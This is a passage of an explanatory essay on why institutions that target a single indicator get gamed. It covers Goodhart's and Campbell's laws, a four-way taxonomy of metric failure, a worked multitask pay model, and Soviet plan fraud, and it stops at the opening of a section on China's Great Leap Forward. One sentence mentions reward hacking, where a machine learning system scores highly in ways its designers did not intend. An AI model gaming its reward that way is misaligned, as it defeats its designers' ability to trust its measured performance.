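# Why institutions that target a single indicator get gamed

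## Indicators, targets and gaming, with a worked model

In the 1960s some American jurisdictions judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of recorded crimes that the police solve. A low rate brought public and administrative pressure, and officers could easily raise it by not recording a citizen's complaint, or by waiting to record it until the case was solved. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes a more elaborate method that the sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the better the deal. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. A false confession raised the clearance rate as much as a true one, and it left the real burglar free.

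Governments, regulators and companies manage many things by single numbers like this. A goal is what the institution wants, such as health, learning or public safety, and usually nobody can measure it fully. An indicator (also called a metric or proxy) is a number that tracks part of the goal. An indicator becomes a target when someone attaches rewards or penalties to it. Gaming means raising the targeted indicator by means that do not serve the goal, whether or not those means are lawful. The false confessions were gaming, and a legal decision to move detectives from murders to shoplifting because shoplifters are easier to catch would be gaming too.

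The definition of a goal assumes that the institution has one. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that a committee whose members hold different values may have no coherent goal for any indicator to track. The cases in the following sections mostly avoid this problem, since it is fairly clear what the planners, ministers or managers wanted.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

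The best-known statement of the problem comes from British monetary policy. In the late 1960s economists disagreed about whether the demand for money, meaning how much money households and firms want to hold, could be predicted from incomes, prices and interest rates. The Bank of England assigned Charles Goodhart, a young monetary economist, to find out. In 1970 Goodhart and Andrew Crockett published estimates from past data which suggested that the relationship was quite stable, both for narrow money (M1, which excludes time deposits) and for broad money (M3, which includes them). Goodhart (1997), in the memoir *Whither Now?*, explains that if the relationship was stable, the Bank could steer the quantity of money by moving interest rates. It would then no longer need the direct credit controls that it had imposed on the main banks, more or less continuously, since 1939, and it lifted them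 in 1971.

Broad money then grew far faster than the estimates implied. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper of 1974, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with actual growth over the next ten quarters. The M3 equation forecast too little growth in nine of the ten, and the error was statistically significant in eight of those. Over the whole period M3 rose by about 75 per cent. M1 rose by only about 20 per cent, and its equation's errors were significant in just two quarters. Hacche attributed the difference to the reform. The big clearing banks, which had kept to an agreed deposit rate, began to bid for large deposits at market rates, and companies moved money into those deposits that they would earlier have held in some other form. At times a company with good credit could borrow from a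 bank and redeposit the money with the banking system at a profit, which raised M3 without financing anything.

Some economists thought instead that the authorities had let too much money into the economy, leaving people with more than they wanted to hold. Hacche replied that such an excess should also have appeared in M1, and it had not. But the evidence only partly supported Hacche's own explanation. Adding the new market rate on deposits to the M3 equation made the results more sensible but did not remove all the forecasting errors.

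Goodhart introduced his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, in what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote". Money-demand equations had performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the equation for the monetary aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator almost always performed worst. The law holds that any regular pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law*, a later essay by Goodhart (reposted in 2018), gives this wording and describes the law as a throwaway line based on only limited observation.

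Hardly anyone in this story was gaming a target. No one paid or punished the banks according to M3. They competed for deposits because the reform allowed them to, and the old statistical relationship broke because the rules it depended on were gone. In his essay, Goodhart therefore places the law close to the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy mislead about the new one. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, and may hold back from acting when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the result.

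Campbell reached a similar law separately and may have done so first, since the 1976 printing of his paper records that he presented a version of it in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. His subject was the evaluation of social programmes. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell spoke of "laws" in the plural because both the indicator and the work it measures can be corrupted, as happened in the police case.

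Campbell's most persuasive example compares vote counts with census figures in Chicago. People in the region trusted the census but not the vote totals, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, which gave many people a reason to tamper with them. Until recently, hardly any political decision had depended on the census. He also discussed the "body count" of the Vietnam War, which the American military introduced as a cautious replacement for inflated estimates of enemy casualties, since it included only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to rate battalions by it, and having bodies to count became an aim in itself, which Campbell connected with the massacre of villagers at My Lai. He made a similar case about achievement tests in schools. He described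 his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and named some indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, including the American cost-of-living index. His law is best read as a claim that using an indicator to make decisions creates pressure to distort it, which varies in strength and which safeguards can resist.

The best-known wording appeared two decades later in Strathern's (1997) *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had given a version of the sentence the year before in a chapter on accountability. The new wording is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned a statistical regularity linking a quantity that the authorities could influence to another that they cared about. Strathern's version applies to any measure and omits his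 qualifier "tend to".

Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the wider claim is false. A thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature, yet the temperature remains a good measure of how warm the room is. Someone who wants to eliminate smallpox can safely judge progress by the number of infections. Central banks have largely given up intermediate targets such as M3 and now target inflation directly. Davies takes Goodhart's law to mean that one should target the thing one cares about, even if something related is easier to measure.

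Targeting the outcome itself is a good answer to Goodhart's problem, because it removes the risk that a proxy will drift away from the outcome. It is a weaker answer to Campbell's, because people can still distort the record. A count of smallpox cases is an excellent measure as long as the people who do the counting have nothing to fear from a high figure, and a thermostat works partly because the room cannot manipulate the reading. Davies allows for this by treating gaming as a more general and complicated problem than the one Goodhart described. Manheim draws the same distinction, saying that Campbell looked at participants who exploit a metric and Goodhart at an inference that fails when the rules change.

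### Four ways in which an indicator can fail

The name "Goodhart's law" covers very different problems, so *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them by mechanism. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and so favours whatever scores highly on M. The paper describes four ways the connection between M and G can fail.

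The first is regressional failure. Any imperfect metric is partly goal and partly error, so whoever selects for a high score also selects for error in the favourable direction. Suppose that a health ministry scores its hospitals, that each score is the hospital's true quality plus a measurement error, and that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. The ministry picks out a hospital that scores 4 units above average. Half of the variation among scores comes from error, so the best estimate is that half of this hospital's lead comes from error too. Its expected quality is only 2 units above average. In general the expected lead in quality is the lead in the score multiplied by

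var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)),

where var stands for variance, the square of the spread. If the errors had half the spread of quality, the same score would predict a lead of 3.2 units, and if they had twice the spread, only 0.8.

This effect occurs with every inexact metric, even when nobody cheats, but in this simple case it is fairly harmless. A hospital that scores 4 is still better, on average, than one that scores 3, so the ministry is right to prefer it and errs only if it expects the full 4 units. Manheim gives the example that height correlates with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest of all.

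Extremal failure occurs when an extreme value of the metric lies in a region where the relationship observed in ordinary conditions does not hold. Sometimes the observers had fitted too simple a rule. Suppose the goal equals 10x − x², where x is the indicator. Someone who has seen only values of x between 0 and 1 will have watched the goal climb from 0 to 9 in nearly a straight line, and will forecast 45 at x = 5 and 90 at x = 10. The true figures are 25 and 0. The goal peaks at x = 5, and pushing the indicator past that peak, so that the goal falls, is called over-optimisation. In other cases the rule was right where people learned it, but a different process takes over at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for, so that the usual relation between measured wind and damage no longer applies.

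In causal failure, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the indicator and the goal. For example, a planner who uses an accurate map of wind speeds to build many windmills in the windiest place will change the wind there. The simplest form is direct manipulation of the metric, as when a teacher who wants pupils to learn more just raises their marks. The British experience with M3 fits this type best, because the reform that relied on the old relationship also changed the banking system that had produced it.

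The fourth type, adversarial failure, involves other people with aims of their own. Some act on what they know the regulator will select for, even though it has offered them nothing. For example, an applicant may take easy courses because universities look at average grades. In other cases the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story, which they describe as supposed history, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Adversarial failure differs from the other three types because people bring it about through them, by exploiting error, pushing the indicator into extreme regions, or altering it directly.

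Some of these failures can therefore happen without anyone scheming. In later sections, an optimiser is any process that searches for the actions that score highest on a given measure, so a factory manager and a computer program can both be optimisers. Engineers call it reward hacking when a machine learning system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend.

### Forms that gaming takes

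People who work under a target tend to game it in a small number of ways. One is effort diversion, which means shifting effort from unmeasured work to measured work. Campbell took an example from Peter Blau's study of government employment offices. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. When managers rated them by job placements, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the service, a practice known as "creaming".

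Misreporting means changing the recorded number without changing the thing it records. According to Campbell, the main effect of President Nixon's campaign against crime was to corrupt crime statistics, as police forces left offences unrecorded or classed them as less serious than they were. The temptation to misreport arises even where no bonus is at stake. Holmström (2016), in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, recalls a first job at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, collecting data from its factories for a computer model that would advise top management on where to invest. The factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans enough money. After some months Holmström concluded that reasonable data would be very hard to obtain and proposed abandoning the model.

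In the ratchet effect, people hold back this year because good results would raise next year's target, as managers of Soviet factories did under annual plans. The threshold effect occurs when the target is a pass mark. Performance bunches just past the mark, and people neglect cases far from it. If a training centre is paid for every trainee who scores 60 or more, its staff gain most by helping those who would otherwise get 57, and gain nothing by helping a trainee at 20 or one at 85.

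An institution can often detect these practices with an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal that carries no rewards. Nobody gains by manipulating the audit measure, so a widening gap between the two suggests that the first has become unreliable.

### A job with two tasks

Economists understand effort diversion better than any other form of gaming, because it does not depend on dishonesty and they can derive it from ordinary assumptions about pay. In their early models, the employee had only one task and chose how hard to work at it. The employer saw a result that depended partly on effort and partly on luck. Tying pay closely to that result gave the employee a strong incentive but also exposed them to more risk, so the best contract balanced incentive against risk.

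This theory had trouble with an obvious fact. Many employees receive a fixed wage, even in jobs where the employer could measure output well and where workers would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained it by giving the employee several tasks. In their model an agent chooses a list of efforts t, at a personal cost C(t). The efforts bring the employer a benefit B(t), which may be impossible to observe, and they also generate a set of signals x, each of which depends on the efforts and on random noise. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus αᵀx, so that each entry in α is the rate of pay on one signal. The agent dislikes risk to a degree r, and the matrix Σ describes how noisy the signals are. The best contract makes

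B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

as large as possible, given that the agent will respond to α by choosing whichever efforts suit the agent best. The last term is the cost of exposing the agent to risk.

When a job involves several tasks, a bonus makes people work harder and also directs their attention to particular tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can then be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it for the agent's time become harder to measure.

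A small numerical example shows the mechanism. It is an illustration in the spirit of their model, with the numbers made up for the purpose, and it leaves out risk. A machinist in a workshop puts effort a into producing pieces, which the firm counts, and effort u into looking after the machine, which it cannot observe. The firm pays a bonus b for each unit of a. The machinist also has some motive of their own, of strength s, to do both parts of the job properly. Effort is tiring, and increasingly so. The machinist chooses a and u to maximise

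b·a + s(a + u) − ½(a² + u² + 2γau).

The first term is the bonus, the second is the satisfaction of doing the work, and the third is the cost of effort. The number γ sets how strongly the tasks compete. If γ is 0, work on one task doesn't make the other more tiring. If γ is 1, the cost becomes ½(a + u)², which depends only on total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on this case.

At the best choice, a little more effort on either task brings in exactly as much as it costs. For the pieces this gives b + s = a + γu, and for the machine it gives s = u + γa. With s = 1 and γ = 0.5 the solution is

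a = (b + 0.5) / 0.75 and u = 0.5(1 − b) / 0.75,

which holds until b reaches 1, where u hits zero. The bonus raises a and lowers u. To complete the example, let the value of the work to the firm, before pay and the cost of effort, be a·u. Pieces from a neglected machine are worth nothing, and so is a beautifully kept machine that produces no pieces.

| Bonus (b) | Measured effort (a) | Unmeasured effort (u) | Total effort (a + u) | Value to the firm (a·u) |
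|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A weak bonus helps. At b = 0.25 the machinist makes 50% more pieces than under a fixed wage, and the loss of maintenance is not yet serious, so value rises from 0.44 to its maximum of 0.50. At b = 0.5 the gain has disappeared, and at b = 1 the machinist gives up maintenance entirely and the value of the work is zero. The indicator and total effort rise throughout, so a supervisor would see people working harder than ever. The firm's own figures would not show that the step from 0 to 0.25 raised value while the step from 0.5 to 1 destroyed it, but an audit of the state of the machines would show this at once.

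This result depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the tasks compete for effort. If they don't (γ = 0), a bonus of 1 raises measured effort from 1 to 2 and leaves maintenance unchanged, so value doubles. As the tasks compete more strongly, the largest useful bonus shrinks quickly. At γ = 0.75 the best bonus is only about 0.04, and a bonus of 0.33 stops maintenance altogether. At γ = 1 no bonus is useful, because even the smallest draws all effort into piecework. Under a fixed wage, the machinist is then indifferent between the two tasks and has no reason to refuse an instruction to divide effort equally, which yields a value of 0.25. In this case a fixed wage is the best the firm can do, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument.

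The result also depends on the formula for value. Value falls all the way to zero because the product a·u makes the tasks complements, so each is worthless without the other. If value were the sum a + u, it would equal the total effort in the table and rise with every bonus shown. But even with a sum, a bonus can reduce value if the unmeasured work is important enough. If a unit of maintenance is worth three times a unit of piecework, value starts to fall with the first penny of bonus, dropping from 2.67 without a bonus to 2.00 at b = 1.

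The result also depends on the machinist's own motive, s. If s were zero, nobody would look after the machine under any contract, and the firm would have nothing to lose by paying for pieces. So the damage is greatest where people were previously doing unmeasured work of their own accord. The example holds s constant as the bonus rises, but if payment by results also weakened the motive, value would fall sooner. The example also gives the machinist no way to falsify the count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for falsification, since its signals can respond to activities that the employer does not want, such as manipulating accounts.

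Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence from how firms hire and pay. Electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent representatives when some parts of a salesperson's performance are hard to measure. Franchisees face steep financial incentives, while managers of identical company-owned outlets receive no incentive pay. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. These patterns support the model only indirectly. They show that firms often avoid strong incentives where the model implies they should, but other theories of why firms exist can explain some of the same facts. The patterns also don't measure how much unmeasured work is lost when an employer uses strong incentives anyway. Holmström's lecture gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to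 create phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

In the model, a single target is safest when the indicator covers everything the institution cares about, so that there is no u to neglect. A target is also safe when the remaining work does not compete with the measured work, either by its nature or because someone else does it. If the workshop employed a mechanic on a fixed wage to maintain the machines, it could pay the machinist by the piece with much less risk, provided it also checked the quality of the pieces. Where the tasks do compete, a weak enough incentive may still do more good than harm, as the second row of the table shows. All of these cases also require that the people under the target cannot alter the count, a condition that failed for the police and their clearance rate.

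## Soviet output plans

Stalin's government replaced markets with central planning at the end of the 1920s. For the next six decades, the state judged each factory mainly by whether it had fulfilled its output plan, and much of the information about that came from the factory itself. A factory director could therefore falsify the output count as well as neglect the machines, whereas the machinist in the worked example could only neglect the machine.

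### How a target reached a factory

The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, set the priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among individual factories, farms and offices. *The central planning model of the Soviet Union of 1950-1970s* (Popov, 2022) describes how the plan grew more detailed on the way down. Gosplan, the state planning committee, balanced supply and demand for about 2,000 broad groups of products. A separate supply committee broke these into about 15,000 groups, and the industrial ministries into about 50,000. When officials matched suppliers with users, they divided each of these into 10 or 15 specific products. If the figures did not balance, planners, ministries and enterprises bargained over who could produce more or manage with less. The enterprises then signed delivery contracts with one another,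 and the approved plan became law.

The plan covered at most 750,000 items, while the economy produced about 25 million varieties of goods. Factories therefore decided much of what mattered to users, such as the exact size or finish of a part.

Missing the plan could cost a Soviet factory director a large bonus. The economist Joseph Berliner studied Soviet managers in the 1950s, partly by interviewing emigrants. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports his finding that a director whose monthly output fell short by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and up to 200 per cent in individual cases. The encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* gives a similar range, 40 to 60 per cent of monthly salary, with more for exceeding the plan. Other managers at the factory shared in the bonus, so a director who missed the plan let them down too. Repeated failure could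 lead to a reprimand, a transfer or lasting damage to a career.

Because the bonus depended on reaching 100 per cent of plan, a director at 99 per cent had a great deal to gain from finding, borrowing or inventing the last one per cent. Incentives this strong may encourage fraud in market economies too. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6 per cent of companies that gave their senior executives no performance-related pay had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 per cent of companies where it made up more than half of executives' pay. The two groups may also have differed in other ways that affect fraud.

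### The giant nail and the ruble target

In the best-known story about Soviet planning, a nail factory made vast quantities of tiny nails when planners set its quota by number, and a few enormous ones when they switched to weight. Contributors to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange linked the enormous nail to a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954. In the cartoon, a worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager replies that it doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its plan. *Newsweek* reported in 1957 that a real factory on the Volga had switched from small nails to large ones when its quota changed, and had never made medium ones. None of the contributors found independent evidence of that factory, so *Newsweek* may have repeated a joke as fact.

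Weight targets did distort real production. The same contributors found a documented case in which a chemical equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and the plan measured its output by weight. Their source, a book on Soviet planning, also describes a general problem with rolled metal. Western economists had recognised the weaknesses of such indicators by the late 1950s, in Berliner's book and in Nove (1958), *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*.

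Most of the targets that mattered, however, were in rubles. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) explains how the planners tried to stop factories from meeting a ruble quota simply by charging more. They gave each product a fixed plan price, based on its costs in some past year, and valued output at that price. But a new or improved product had no past price, so the planners had to set its price from costs that the producer reported, and they had little means of judging whether the improvement was real.

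Suppose a factory has a quota of one million rubles and makes pumps with a plan price of 1,000 rubles, so it must produce 1,000 of them. It changes the casing, reports higher costs and gets the price raised to 1,100 rubles. Now 910 pumps are enough to meet the quota. The factory has to put effort into the redesign and into arguing for the higher price, but it makes 90 fewer pumps. Berliner called such changes "simulated" innovation when they were of no use to the buyer.

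Harrison and Kim estimate this hidden inflation by comparing official Soviet growth rates with those of the United States Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which tried to remove it. Between 1951 and 1987, machinery output grew by 11.2 per cent a year according to official figures and 5.6 per cent according to the CIA. Over 36 years, output would grow to about 46 times its starting level at the official rate and about seven times at the CIA's. For fuels, the rates were almost the same, at 5.6 and 5.5 per cent. This may be because a factory can redesign a machine every few years, while coal stays much the same. The CIA figures serve as an audit measure because Soviet managers' bonuses did not depend on them, although critics complained that they still relied too heavily on Soviet statistics.

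### Fraud in the archives

Hidden inflation involved real goods, but Soviet managers also added fictional goods to their reports. The practice was so familiar that it had its own name, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". It was a crime because the plan had the force of law. For decades, Western scholars knew about it mainly from a censored press and from emigrants, many of whom had only second-hand knowledge. Harrison instead used two sets of records from Soviet courts and party investigators.

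The first set comes from a crackdown on *pripiski* that the government ordered in a secret decree in July 1946. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. They convicted almost everyone charged, usually sent them to prison, and sentenced four people to death. The republics' justice ministries had to report to Moscow each month, and the nine that did so summarised 59 of the trials, often in a few lines.

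The second set comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. In the late 1950s it received more than 10,000 petitions a year and chose about 1,000 to investigate. Its files from 1943 to 1962 contain only 101 cases of plan fraud. The investigators rejected 13 and considered the other 88 proven.

In the trials, the fraud concealed an average shortfall of 25 per cent of the plan. In the party investigations, the average was 22 per cent, and a fraud typically lasted seven or eight months. These averages are based on the few records that give a percentage, 10 trials and 29 investigations. The cases are also not a random sample. Russia listed 121 trials but described only a quarter of them, and Harrison thinks officials probably chose serious or complicated ones. The figures therefore show that managers could hide very large shortfalls for months, but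 we cannot use them to estimate the size of an ordinary fraud.

From the party investigations, which are much more detailed, Harrison distinguishes four types of fraud.

| Type | How the manager covered the shortfall | Cases | Share in agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Secret reserves of equipment, labour or land | 5 | 20% |
| Coinsurance | Output borrowed from the next period, with the buyer's agreement | 21 | 0% |
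| Simple fraud | Substandard or invented output | 15 | 20% |
| Joint venture | Fictitious or repeated sales arranged with the buyer | 23 | 96% |

Some cases involved more than one type, and another 31 could not fit the scheme because the reports gave too little detail.

In self-insurance, the factory produced the required output but used more resources than it declared. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which made its yields look higher than they were. Only five such cases reached the investigators, perhaps because the method worked so well. In each, the fraud was discovered after an insider complained about other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism.

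The clearest example of coinsurance is tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, a centre of war production in the Urals. On 31 August 1943 the factory told Moscow that it had completed its August plan. It actually finished on 15 September, so at the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's quota to make. The provincial party secretary knew about the shortfall and, instead of exposing it, told the director to finish the September plan by 5 October, which meant working at more than two and a half times the planned pace. On 2 October the factory reported to Moscow that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, which it really finished on 15 October. It reported no output for the first two weeks of October because it had already counted the tanks it was making in its September report.

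The factory thus made one month's quota between 15 September and 15 October. It was keeping pace with the plan but running half a month late, and each false report hid the same delay. The scheme might have gone on for some time, but on 6 October the minister of the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble, which was probably how the fraud came out.

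A manager who had no hope of catching up might commit outright fraud. Cheliabinsk's builders finished more than half of their 1960 housing plan in December. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plastering, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roof. The same thing had happened in the two previous years. In 1959 the city's executive had illegally cut its building plan, still failed to complete it properly, and shared out a million rubles in bonuses. Elsewhere a transport depot recorded journeys that its drivers had never made.

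The most elaborate schemes were joint ventures. In November 1960 the Ukrainian government was short of potatoes and allowed farms to meet their quotas with certificates for potatoes that they would store and deliver in spring. Officials in Ovruch district gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons, and the state procurement office paid the farms 680,000 rubles. The farms would have to buy back any potatoes they failed to deliver, at the retail price. In spring they had none to deliver and paid 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. In fact, the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and towns in eastern Ukraine had gone without the potatoes.

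### Why buyers and superiors colluded

Buyers would notice if they received a certificate instead of potatoes, so most large frauds needed their cooperation. Buyers who expected the goods a few weeks late had good reason to stay silent and keep the supplier's goodwill. In a joint venture, the buyer gained directly because the fictitious sale also counted towards the buyer's own plan.

Party officials also won promotion by reporting that the farms and factories they supervised had fulfilled their plans, so exposing a subordinate would have damaged their own record. Their superiors in Moscow hesitated to punish managers too, partly because experienced ones were scarce. Managers also regularly had to break rules to get supplies or keep production going, and Harrison argues that the leadership often could not tell whether a manager had done so out of loyalty or self-interest. The party settled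 four out of five proven cases of fraud with a transfer or something milder, and considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. The severity of the penalty was unrelated to the size of the fraud.

People who complained took a greater risk. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a procurement office in the region of Riazan, south-east of Moscow, wrote to the party control commission and to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He said village shops and farms were exchanging meat receipts, and asked where the meat was. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) recounts that the local party secretary called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. The secretary also collected more than 60 signatures on a letter denying the story. Evtiukhin backed down, although his story was true.

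### The Riazan meat campaign

The fraud Evtiukhin had seen was part of a national campaign. In December 1958 Khrushchev committed the country to matching American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Riazan had reported 48,400 tons for 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. At the end of December the regional party pledged 75,000. A few days later one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived and asked for 150,000, or "three plans" in one year. Aleksei Larionov, the region's party leader, agreed, and the pledge appeared on the front page of *Pravda*.

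By autumn the region had too few cattle to keep this promise. Larionov set up a commission that requisitioned animals from farms and households, telephoning district officials at night to demand hundreds of tons by morning. Farms slaughtered stock on a huge scale, including young cattle they needed to maintain their herds. On 16 December 1959 Riazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons, but the true figure was about 60,000.

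Gorlizki describes three ways officials made up the difference. First, agents bought 39,500 tons of meat and cattle in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow shops, for 237 million rubles. This was legal, but it only moved meat from one place to another. Second, officials counted 31,200 tons of cattle that the farms had weighed but kept back for fattening. They counted some of these animals twice and invented others. Third, at least 16,800 tons came from circular sales. Cooperatives received meat to sell to local people but sold it back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again as new. Together with the real 60,000 tons, these amounts come to 147,500 tons, close to the figure in the newspapers.

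The scheme could not last, because the farms were now almost 350 million rubles in debt and had fewer animals, yet Larionov had promised 200,000 tons of meat for 1960. Other regions had made similar pledges, and they could not all fulfil them by buying meat from one another. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, as Moscow prepared to dismiss him, and the affair became a public scandal in January 1961. Moscow replaced many regional leaders, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. No one in Riazan faced criminal charges.

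Pressure from above does not fully explain the fraud, as Gorlizki shows by comparing Riazan with Kirov, another farming region. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as domineering as Larionov and just as determined to win the meat race. Kirov also bought in some 37,000 tons of meat in 1959, but its circular sales came to less than 1,000 tons and its held-back cattle to 3,100. Pcheliakov constantly dismissed officials, while Larionov protected and promoted his. Of 18 district secretaries Larionov relied on, 15 were still in office after four years, and members of his inner circle ran all five districts with the most circular sales. Gorlizki concludes that officials took the greatest risks where they trusted one another to keep quiet. The comparison covers only two regions, and archives contain little direct evidence of trust, but it suggests that the same target can produce very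 different amounts of fraud.

### Equal cheating

Anyone using Soviet statistics had to decide how much such fraud mattered. In 1956 Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. He argued that Soviet managers surely exaggerated their output, but that there was no reason to think they did so more in one year than in another, so the growth rate was probably about right. If every factory overstates its output by 5 per cent every year, reported output is too high but the reported growth rate is correct. If the overstatement rises from 5 to 10 per cent, however, an economy that has not grown will appear to have grown by almost 5 per cent.

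The cases of cheating in Harrison's party investigations cluster in three waves, during the war, around 1952 and, most dramatically, around 1960, with few or none in between. This contradicts the assumption that cheating was steady. Nearly all the wartime cases were coinsurance, while joint ventures dominated the last wave. Bursts of investigation could also produce such waves, but a crackdown should sweep up many minor cases and so lower the average loss, and in these records the average loss was larger in years with more cases. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about fraud in agriculture.

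This is good but not conclusive evidence against Nove's law. The files contain fewer than five cases a year on average, and nobody knows how the commission chose them. In a year of national scandal, it may have looked for more cases and preferred larger ones. Harrison attributes the waves to imitation, with managers becoming bolder as they saw others getting away with fraud, until there were too many false claims to hide.

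Harrison largely agrees with Nove about the long run. Some schemes only moved output from one month to another, and investigators often had fictional goods removed from the figures, so *pripiski* probably did little to distort growth over several decades. Figures for individual years are much less reliable. Hidden inflation is a more likely cause of long-run exaggeration, because price increases accumulate from year to year. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) compares estimates of average growth in national income from 1950 to 1987. The official rate was 5.2 per cent a year, while the CIA and the dissident Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin both estimated 3.8 per cent.

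### Holding back

Soviet managers also had reason to limit output, because planners based each target on the last result. The hidden reserves in the self-insurance cases fit this ratchet effect well. Managers had to conceal spare equipment and land partly because planners who learned of them would have demanded that the factory use them.

Harrison found another sign of the ratchet in managers' false reports. A manager inventing figures could have claimed 110 or 120 per cent of plan and collected a larger bonus, but in the 16 cases that record the claim, the lowest was 100 per cent and the median only 100.9. Managers may have kept their claims low because they feared a higher target next year, although a modest lie was also less likely to attract attention. These figures cover only what managers claimed, so they do not show how much real output honest managers held back. *The ratchet, tautness,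 and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, disputes on theoretical grounds the conventional view that the ratchet makes managers produce below their potential.

Larionov pledged 150,000 tons, which risked an even higher target the next year but immediately brought him fame and Khrushchev's favour. The prospect of a higher target restrains only people who give enough weight to the next year.

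### Growth despite the fraud

The Soviet economy grew for decades while managers gamed their targets. Western estimates Popov cites show output per worker rising by 5.8 per cent a year in the 1950s, 3.0 per cent in the 1960s and 2.1 per cent in the 1970s. Until 1973 the Soviet Union was slowly catching up with the United States. Output targets helped direct a very large share of resources into factories, mines and power stations, and much of the output that managers reported was real.

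Most of the emigrants scholars interviewed described falsification as common but small. Berliner's informants said managers often "borrowed" a few days' output from the next month but rarely made up a figure entirely. A former ministry official told another pair of researchers that no serious person falsified reports, because everyone was checking all the time. These accounts fit the archives if the investigators mostly saw the exceptional cases. Harrison suggests that as few as one minor fraud in a thousand may have entered the records. This estimate is very rough because it uses a ratio of minor to major misconduct taken from surveys of scientists.

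Harrison and Kim found that managers often spent their illicit gains on their firm's objectives instead of pocketing them. They argue that tough plans encouraged this, and that when planners eased the pressure in the mid-1970s, managers kept more for themselves and growth slowed. Popov attributes most of the slowdown to ageing factories and equipment, which planners failed to replace because they kept diverting investment to relieve shortages. A rise in false reporting is not the main cause in either account.

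Lying could even do less harm than trying to meet an impossible target honestly. Harrison points out that Riazan could have come closer to its pledge without lying by slaughtering still more of its animals, but that would have left consumers with even less meat in later years.

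## Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward

Soviet officials usually overstated output to hide a shortfall that had already happened. False reports did more direct harm in China between 1958 and 1960, because the state used reported harvests to decide how much grain to take from the villages. Since 1953 the state had been the only legal buyer of grain. After each harvest the farms delivered a quota, which the state sent to the towns, exported or stored, and the villagers lived on what remained. They could not legally buy food elsewhere, and most could not move away.

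In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly and to raise farm output by merging farms into very large communes. Famine followed from 1959 to 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths, mostly in the countryside.

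### Competing harvest claims

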